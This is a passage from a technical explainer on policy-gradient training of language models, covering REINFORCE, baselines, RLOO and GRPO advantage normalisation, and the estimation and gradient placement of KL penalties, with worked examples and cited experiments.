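This sum still runs over every possible response, and sampling cannot estimate it in this form because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, solves the problem. It allows us to replace $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$:

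$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \psi(y)\big], \qquad \psi(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient is now an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. Statisticians call $\psi$ the *score function*, a name unrelated to reward scores. $\psi$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest.

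The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so $\psi$ is also a sum over tokens, and standard training software can compute it. In an agent task, the probability of an episode also includes the environment's probabilities. Lambert shows that these drop out of $\psi$ because they do not depend on $\theta$. A developer can therefore train a coding agent without a model of how the computer will respond to its commands.

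With one response to each of $N$ prompts, the estimator is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \psi_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \hat g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that the update looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the training examples itself. When the reward is 0 or 1, REINFORCE makes the right responses more probable and ignores the wrong ones. If every response is wrong, the update is zero, so a policy that never succeeds cannot start to learn this way.

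Suppose a prompt has one right response and one wrong one, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ gives the right one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $\psi$ is $1-p$ for the right response and $-p$ for the wrong one. At $p = 0.9$, the REINFORCE estimate is 0.1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.09, which equals the true slope, $p(1-p)$.

### Why subtracting a baseline helps

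Adding 10 to every reward would not change which responses are better, but it would make the REINFORCE estimate much noisier. The added 10 would strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, and these pushes would cancel only on average. Reward models can add such an offset because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward. It adds no bias, because the average of $\psi$ is zero:

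$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\psi(y)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument for each token separately, so the baseline for a token may depend on the text before it, as the critic in PPO does.

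The baseline does affect the variance. For one response, the estimate $(r-b)\psi$ has total variance

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\psi\|^2 (r-b)^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|^2,$$

and only the first term depends on $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best baseline,

$$b^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\psi\|^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\psi\|^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards in which responses with long gradients count for more. If the squared length of $\psi$ is uncorrelated with the reward, $b^*$ is simply the prompt's expected reward, $V(x)$. Zhou and colleagues make this assumption when they prove that the expected reward is the best baseline. For a reward of 0 or 1, the baseline then cuts the first term from $V\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$ to $V(1-V)\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$. This is a tenfold reduction on a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, but only a 10% reduction at 0.1, where most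 rewards are already zero.

When the assumption fails, subtracting the expected reward can increase the variance. In the two-response policy at $p = 0.9$, the rare wrong response has a gradient nine times as long as the right one. The variance is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0576 with a baseline of 0.9. The best baseline is 0.1, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.09 after either response, so the variance is zero. In a real language model, thousands of choices of wording contribute to the length of $\psi$, so its link with correctness is probably much weaker, but it may not vanish. If wrong answers tend to be longer, their gradients are probably longer too, and the best baseline is somewhat below the expected reward.

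### Using the other responses as the baseline

Nobody knows $V(x)$, but a developer who samples $G$ responses to the same prompt can estimate it from their rewards. The *leave-one-out* method, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - b_i.$$

Given the prompt, the other responses are independent of $y_i$, so the average of $b_i \psi_i$ is the average of $b_i$ times the average of $\psi_i$. Because the average of $\psi_i$ is zero, the product is zero and the estimate remains unbiased.

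It may seem simpler to subtract the mean of the whole group, $\bar r$. But that mean includes $r_i$, so a good response raises its own baseline. The sum of the group's rewards is $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

With $G$ responses per prompt, the expected update is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. It is half the true length with two responses, three quarters with four and 98% with 64. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the direction is correct and a higher learning rate makes up for the lost length. Otherwise, prompts with more responses get more weight.

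GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier gives four responses the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$.

| Weight on $\psi_i$ | Right response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward (REINFORCE) | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 1 | −0.33 |
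| Divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, as in the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which changes the last row to 1.5 and −0.5. In each of the last three rows, the weight on the right response is three times as large as the weight on each wrong one and has the opposite sign. For this group alone, the three methods would therefore move the parameters in the same direction by different amounts. Dividing by the standard deviation affects the direction only when the update combines several groups, because it gives some groups more weight relative to others.

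If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With eight responses, this happens 43% of the time on a prompt with a success rate of 0.1. Some systems discard such groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages in the remaining groups are then biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it.

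Whether this biases the whole update depends on what replaces the discarded groups. With RLOO, the direction of the expected update stays correct if the replacements are new prompts drawn at random. Groups from hard prompts are kept less often, but they contribute more when they are kept, and the two effects cancel. If the developer instead keeps sampling the same prompt until it yields a mixed group, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 gets about 1.8 times its proper weight.

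### An average over pairs

The leave-one-out estimate for one prompt can also be written as an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - b_i)\,\psi_i = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)(\psi_i - \psi_j).$$

This is because $r_i - b_i$ is the average of $r_i - r_j$ over the other responses, so the terms for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ can be combined into one term per pair. Each pair moves the parameters towards the better response and away from the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward, so a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, only the three pairs that include the correct response contribute to the update.

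Statisticians call an average of this kind a *U-statistic*. (The best-of-N estimator that averages over all subsets of responses is another.) Zhou and colleagues identified the group gradient as a U-statistic, which let them apply a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. It splits the estimate into three parts:

$$\hat g(x) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta V(x)}_{\text{true gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - V(x))\,\psi_i - \nabla_\theta V(x)}_{\text{error with a perfect baseline}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (V(x) - b_i)\,\psi_i}_{\text{error from estimating the baseline}}.$$

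The two error terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Gong and colleagues calculated the exact mean squared error for a batch of $P$ prompts:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{c_1}{P} + \frac{c_2}{PG} + \frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ is the noise from a single response with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ comes from estimating the baseline. If the baseline were exactly $V(x)$, only the first two terms would remain. The third term shrinks roughly as $1/G^2$, where $G$ is the group size, so the estimator approaches the perfect-baseline one as $G$ grows.

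The extra error from estimating the baseline shrinks quickly as the group grows. If the length of $\psi$ is unrelated to the reward and the noise in one response is much larger than the gradient itself, then $c_3$ is close to $c_2$, and estimating the baseline multiplies the within-prompt error by about $G/(G-1)$. That is 33% more error with four responses, 14% with eight and less than 2% with 64. For the same number of rollouts, though, a larger group leaves fewer prompts, so the largest group is not necessarily the best.

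Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions, such as three-step additions and single multiplications, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They estimated gradients for three policies: the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version with worked examples in the prompt. For groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses, they measured the mean squared error of the gradient estimate with no baseline, with the leave-one-out baseline, and with the true expected reward as the baseline.

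The estimate with no baseline had the largest error in every case. With eight responses, the leave-one-out error was close to the error with the perfect baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two were almost the same. The error was also smaller for the stronger policies, whose answers varied less. The test used a very small model and short problems, but the result matches what the formula predicts. Another kind of baseline might do better, since Zhou and colleagues proved optimality only among baselines that depend on the prompt alone.

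### What dividing by the standard deviation maximises

RLOO follows the gradient of expected reward, while GRPO follows the gradient of a different objective, which Davis and Recht derived for rewards of 0 or 1. Consider one response in a group, and suppose that $S$ of the other $G-1$ responses are right. The response gets one advantage if it is right and another if it is wrong. Adding the same constant to both advantages would not change the expected update, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so only the gap between them, $\phi_S$, matters. The response's expected contribution to the update is $\phi_S \nabla_\theta V(x)$.

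For groups of four, the advantages are:

| Right among the other three | RLOO if right / wrong | Gap | GRPO if right / wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1.73 / 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.67 / −0.33 | 1 | 1 / −0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.33 / −0.67 | 1 | 0.58 / −1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 / −1 | 1 | 0 / −1.73 | 1.73 |

RLOO's gap is always 1, so its expected update is $\nabla_\theta V(x)$. GRPO's gap is larger when the other responses agree, which happens most often on very easy and very hard prompts. Averaging GRPO's gap over $S$ gives a weight $\kappa$ that depends only on the prompt's success rate. GRPO's expected update is therefore $\kappa(V)\nabla_\theta V$, which is the gradient of $h(V)$, where $h$ is a function with slope $\kappa$.

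In a large group, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{V(1-V)}$, so the weight is close to $1/\sqrt{V(1-V)}$. This is the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{V}$, so GRPO approximately maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{V(x)}\,\big].$$

An extra percentage point of success has a weight of 3.3 on a prompt where the policy succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 2 on a prompt where it succeeds half the time. The two objectives can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose the policy from the earlier example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on equal thirds of the prompts, gets an update that raises the 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the 0.5 to 0.38. The average success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.493, but the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{V}$ rises by 0.014.

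The effect is much weaker in small groups. The gap in the table varies by only about 10% for a group of four, so an improvement at a success rate of 0.1 has 1.05 times the weight of the same improvement at 0.5. This ratio rises to 1.25 with eight responses, 1.47 with 16 and 1.67 in the limit of large groups. With four responses per prompt, GRPO therefore still maximises something very close to the success rate.

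The extra weight on hard and easy prompts does not mean that they dominate the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of a group's $G$ responses are right, GRPO's update for that prompt is exactly

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{right}} - \bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the right and the wrong responses. Without the division, the multiplier is $k(G-k)/G^2$. Both multipliers are largest when the group splits evenly. With one right response out of eight, the multiplier is 66% of its maximum with the division and 44% without it.

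Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on real training data using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured from 64 Llama-3.1-8B responses per problem. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 contribute 13.9% of the update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Both calculations assume that each problem has its own parameter, which is not true of a language model.

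Other weightings lead to other objectives. Davis and Recht show that averaging $\psi$ over only the correct responses, and skipping the prompt when there are none, approximately maximises the average of $\log V(x)$. This objective puts far more weight on hard prompts. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds of success.

Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to interpret when the scores come from a reward model. Four responses with scores of 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 get the same advantages, −1 and +1, as four with scores of 0, 0, 5 and 5, so a trivial difference on one prompt affects the update as much as a serious one on another. The division also removes differences in the reward model's scale between prompts. This would help if, for example, the model had learned to score differences between poems at half their proper size because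 annotators disagreed more about poetry.

### For and against the division

The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that hard prompts need the extra weight. Lambert notes that a group with only one correct answer may come from the kind of problem the policy most needs to learn. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 one-parameter prompts trained for 150 steps, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of this gain may come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage.

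Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a more theoretical justification for the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. The safe step size depends on the objective's curvature, meaning how quickly its gradient changes. The paper proves, for a simplified policy and prompts with a single right response, that the curvature for a prompt is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. That variance is low when the policy nearly always gets a prompt right or wrong, so such prompts tolerate larger steps, which the division provides.

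In Ge and colleagues' analysis, the division multiplies the bound on how slowly training converges by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the reward, so it improves the bound only if that average is below 0.4. In the three-type example, the standard deviations are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, so the factor is 0.92 and the bound hardly improves. The proof also assumes that gradients for different prompts do not interfere and that the algorithm knows each prompt's gradient exactly, so it leaves out sampling noise. In their experiments on school and competition mathematics with a verifier, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training. At 7 billion parameters, the results with and without the division were not statistically distinguishable.

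Liu and colleagues argue against dividing by the group's standard deviation, because doing so weights prompts unequally, while the stated objective does not. Their version, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the group mean, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. It also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does. Under that division, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of each token in a 100-token wrong answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less.

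Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a verifier and compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO. Rewards rose similarly, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but it provides little evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, because they removed both terms together.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice has little effect on accuracy in ordinary math and programming tasks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Removing both terms gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. These differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

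Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with 16 responses per problem and a reward of 1 for passing every unit test. Every response came from the current policy, so GRPO and RLOO differed only in how they calculated advantages. After 768 updates, GRPO solved 40.6% of the test problems with a single response and RLOO solved 41.0%. This result is consistent with the view of Davis and Recht, who see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain success rate. They also point out that a policy that could answer every question correctly would maximise all of these objectives.

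The division does serious harm when the reward depends on a random outcome. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose the event happens 80% of the time, and half the responses in each group predict 0.79 and half predict 0.81. The higher prediction earns 0.025 more when the event happens and 0.100 less when it does not. These differences cancel on average, since $0.8 \times 0.025 = 0.2 \times 0.100$.

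Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, because every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. The higher prediction then scores two standard deviations above the lower one 80% of the time and two below it 20% of the time, so training pushes the policy towards the higher prediction. This repeats at the next step, and the predictions keep rising. In this case the division changes which response is best on a single prompt, as well as reweighting prompts.

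In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest value allowed. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for RLOO and for GRPO without the division, and 0.005 for PPO. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.040 with the other three methods. When each prediction was counted only as a yes or a no, all four methods had nearly the same accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

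## How is the KL penalty estimated, and why can its gradient be wrong?

The KL penalty is an average over the policy's responses, so developers estimate it from the same rollouts as the expected reward. An estimator can have the correct average value and still give the wrong gradient when training software differentiates it. The penalty then leads the policy to a different balance between reward and closeness to the reference model than developers intended, or does not restrain the policy at all.

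### Three estimators

For a response sampled from the policy, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that most training libraries now offer:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The first, $k_1$, is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so its average equals the divergence. For a single response it can be negative, although the divergence never is. Squaring the logarithm makes $k_2$ non-negative but biased. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. The average of $u$ over the policy's responses is $\sum_y \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$, so the added term averages zero and $k_3$ is unbiased. It is also never negative, because $\log u$ cannot exceed $u - 1$.

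Suppose a policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the reference model gives those answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511$.

| Response | $u$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| "No" | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | 1 | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |
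| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 1.099 | 0.561 | 0.299 |

In this case $k_3$ is unbiased and the least noisy. Schulman found similar results with pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. The bias of $k_2$ was 0.2% of the true value at that divergence and 25% at a divergence of 0.5.

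The advantage of $k_3$ disappears when the policy almost never writes something that the reference model often writes. If the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.999 and the reference with probability 0.5, the rare "no" has a $k_3$ of 493. The standard deviation of $k_3$ is then 15.6, compared with 0.22 for $k_1$. A sample of 500 responses will probably miss the rare answer, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, and the $k_3$ estimate is then 0.193 instead of the true KL divergence of 0.685.

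This happens with real language models too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 with $k_1$ and 2.54 with $k_3$. The $k_3$ estimate varied more because of negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the fine-tuned one rarely. It also averaged 6.28, while the other estimators each averaged 6.76. Amini and colleagues attribute the lower average to numerical instability, but a sample that missed the rarest reviews would also lower it.

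### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can apply the penalty in the reward or in the *loss*, the quantity that training software differentiates and minimises. To apply it in the reward, the developer computes the estimate for each response, treats it as a fixed number and subtracts $\beta$ times that number from the reward. If the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself. Early RLHF systems put $k_1$ in the reward, and GRPO made it common to put $k_3$ in the loss.

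The parameters affect the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, because they change both its value for a given response and how often the policy writes that response. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{penalty in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k\,\psi]}_{\text{penalty in the reward}},$$

where $\psi = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, as in the policy gradient. Differentiating in the loss misses the second term, because the software treats the sampled responses as given. Placing the estimate in the reward misses the first. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

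For the three estimators, the derivatives in the loss are

$$\nabla_\theta k_1 = \psi, \qquad \nabla_\theta k_2 = k_1 \psi, \qquad \nabla_\theta k_3 = (1-u)\,\psi.$$

Differentiating $k_1$ in the loss gives $\psi$, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference. Placing $k_1$ in the reward gives the full gradient, $\mathbb{E}[k_1\psi]$, because the term it omits is the average of $\psi$, which is zero. Differentiating $k_2$ in the loss gives the same expected gradient, so $k_2$ has the right gradient even though it estimates the KL incorrectly.

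If the yes/no policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then $\psi$ is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". The true gradient of the divergence is −0.549. It is negative because raising $\theta$ makes "yes" more likely, which brings the policy closer to the reference.

| Estimator and placement | After "yes" | After "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
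| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.106 | −0.405 | −0.149 |

The two $k_3$ rows add up to −0.549, as the product rule requires, so using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss also gives the right gradient.

The −0.4 is the gradient of a different quantity, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Tang and Munos call this restraint incidental. It comes entirely from the term $u - 1$, which was added only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the estimator's average unchanged but multiplies its gradient in the loss by $\lambda$.

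Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the reference and nearly equal when the two models are close, so using $k_3$ in the loss is a reasonable approximation in that case. When the optimal policy is far from the reference, using $k_3$ in the loss leads to a different policy from the one that maximizes the intended objective. Suppose "no" is the correct answer, with a reward of 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The intended objective is highest when the policy answers "no" 99.96% of the time, but training with $k_3$ in the loss settles at 91.1%.

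Placing $k_3$ in the reward is worse. Near the reference, it has almost no effect because the two divergences' gradients nearly cancel. Further away, it can push the policy in the wrong direction. If the policy answers "yes" only 20% of the time, $k_3$ is 2.0 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no". The penalty is larger for the answer the policy should give more often, so it pushes the policy further from the reference.

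When rollouts come from an older policy, none of these placements gives an exact gradient without a correction. Amini and colleagues multiply the estimate by the importance ratio of the whole response and then differentiate the product. This works because the older policy's sampling doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the derivative of the ratio supplies the missing term. But these ratios become extremely uneven for long responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. That gradient is unbiased for fresh rollouts and, for stale ones, generally less biased than the gradient from using $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the loss.

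### Tokens and whole responses

The answers in the example are single tokens. For a longer response, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. Many implementations estimate the divergence at each token and differentiate the sum of the estimates. Even with $k_2$, which gives the right gradient for a single token, this method misses part of the gradient for the whole response, because early tokens also affect how far the models diverge later.

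Suppose the policy and the reference model each open half their responses with "Sure" and half with "Well". After "Sure" they continue identically, and after "Well" their KL divergence is 0.511, so the divergence for the whole response is 0.255. The policy could reduce it by opening with "Sure" more often. A token-level loss doesn't train it to do so, because both models assign the same probabilities to the opening token.

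The full gradient multiplies the log-ratio of the whole response by the gradient of its log-probability. Putting $k_1$ in the reward does the same. Tang and Munos describe two ways to reduce the noise. One is to subtract the average log-ratio of the other responses, as RLOO does with rewards. The other is to drop the log-ratios of earlier tokens from each token's gradient, since the token cannot affect them and they contribute zero on average.

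Applying $k_2$ to the whole response also gives the full gradient. Applying $k_3$ this way is risky, because its $u$ becomes a product over all the tokens and can be enormous. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared whole-response estimators in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't have to write tokens from left to right. $k_2$ remained stable, while $k_3$ caused gradient spikes, and with $k_1$ the policy drifted without restraint and the estimated divergence became negative.

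### What the choice does to training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements, summing the estimates over tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, and checked each answer automatically. They sampled every rollout from the current policy and used RLOO advantages, five responses per prompt, at most 1,024 tokens per response, and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

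| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best accuracy of the four |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some strengths on Qwen and at three of four on Llama |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable, but less accurate than $k_1$ in the reward |

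When training with $k_1$ in the loss was stable, the Qwen model performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the instability in other runs came from the added noise, which grows with $\beta$.

They compared the two stable choices, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, after 250 training steps, averaging accuracy over 32 responses per question and three training runs. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was 6.21% higher, in relative terms, with $k_1$ in the reward. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on, the advantage was 19.06%. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%), so we can't conclude from these results that the correct gradient helps mainly on unfamiliar subjects.

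They also trained the Qwen model for 150 steps with each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for $k_3$ as well as $k_1$. Both versions outperformed using $k_3$ only in the loss. This suggests that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

However, using the same $\beta$ does not make the penalties equally strong. In the yes/no example, $k_3$ in the loss kept the policy much further from the rewarded answer than the correct penalty did. Shah and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ lowered accuracy for both stable choices, so some of the advantage of $k_1$ may come from a weaker effective penalty. Comparing the methods at equal divergence from the reference, or with the best $\beta$ for each, would test this. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no penalty worked best. All these rewards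 came from verifiers, so the experiments do not show which placement best stops a policy from exploiting a learned reward model.

The penalty was more useful with stale rollouts. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with $\beta = 0.005$. Their system generated and trained at the same time, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. It was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, although neither gradient is exact in this setting.

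### Averaging over the next token

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise in the KL estimate with a special case of the potential estimator described earlier, in which the potential is the running log-ratio. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions and then adds up the results:

$$\hat D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

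where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The estimate is never negative, and in the yes/no example it is always exactly 0.511. The models already compute the probabilities it needs, so the extra cost is small.

In the film-review experiment, it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt. When Re and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own fine-tuned model, the standard deviation for a single response fell from 3.32 to 2.05, which cut the variance by about 60%. The reduction depends heavily on the models and the length of the text. For film reviews of up to 256 tokens, the variance fell by only 14%. Between consecutive versions of Gemma-2, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, it fell by 89% to 94%. The reduction is generally larger when the policy and reference are close.

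Amini and colleagues also stated a theorem that their estimator never has higher variance than $k_1$. Re and colleagues disproved it with a two-token example. The policy writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 0.5 each. The reference model writes each of these with probability 0.25 and "bz" with probability 0.5. Both of the policy's responses are twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so $k_1$ is always $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and has zero variance.

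The new estimator gives 0.144 for the response that starts with "a" and 1.242 for the one that starts with "b". Both results include the divergence at the opening token, which is 0.144. After "a", both models always write "x", which adds nothing. After "b", the policy always writes "x" but the reference does so only a third of the time, which adds $\log 3 = 1.099$. The estimates average 0.693 and have a variance of 0.302. With $k_1$, the low log-ratio of "b" is exactly offset by the high log-ratio of the "x" that follows it, but averaging over the opening token removes that offset.

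Such cases are uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues found that $k_1$ had lower variance than the new estimator on 1.5% of 4,096 prompts, and on 12.3% for Tülu-3, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. On the prompts where the new estimator did worse, its variance was typically 13% higher than that of $k_1$. Mixing the two estimators in a fitted proportion brought the typical variance on these prompts to 3% below that of $k_1$.

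The better estimate of the value cannot replace $k_1$ in the reward. In the yes/no example, it would deduct the same 0.511 after either answer, so it would act as a baseline and have no effect on the average gradient. Amini and colleagues warn against a similar substitution in PPO. They derive a separate gradient estimator, which averages over the next token and also includes the effect of earlier tokens on later divergences. Re and colleagues measured this estimator's variance at successive checkpoints of a GPT-2 model in training. It was 35% of the ordinary estimator's variance at step 50 but 92% at step 938, when the policy had moved further from the reference.

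Amini and colleagues used this gradient to train GPT-2 with RLOO, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Reward and divergence varied much less over five runs than with the ordinary gradient. They then trained 18 models with each method, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and selected the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. The new method produced 76% of the selected models, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5.

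## What does a noisy gradient do to a policy update?

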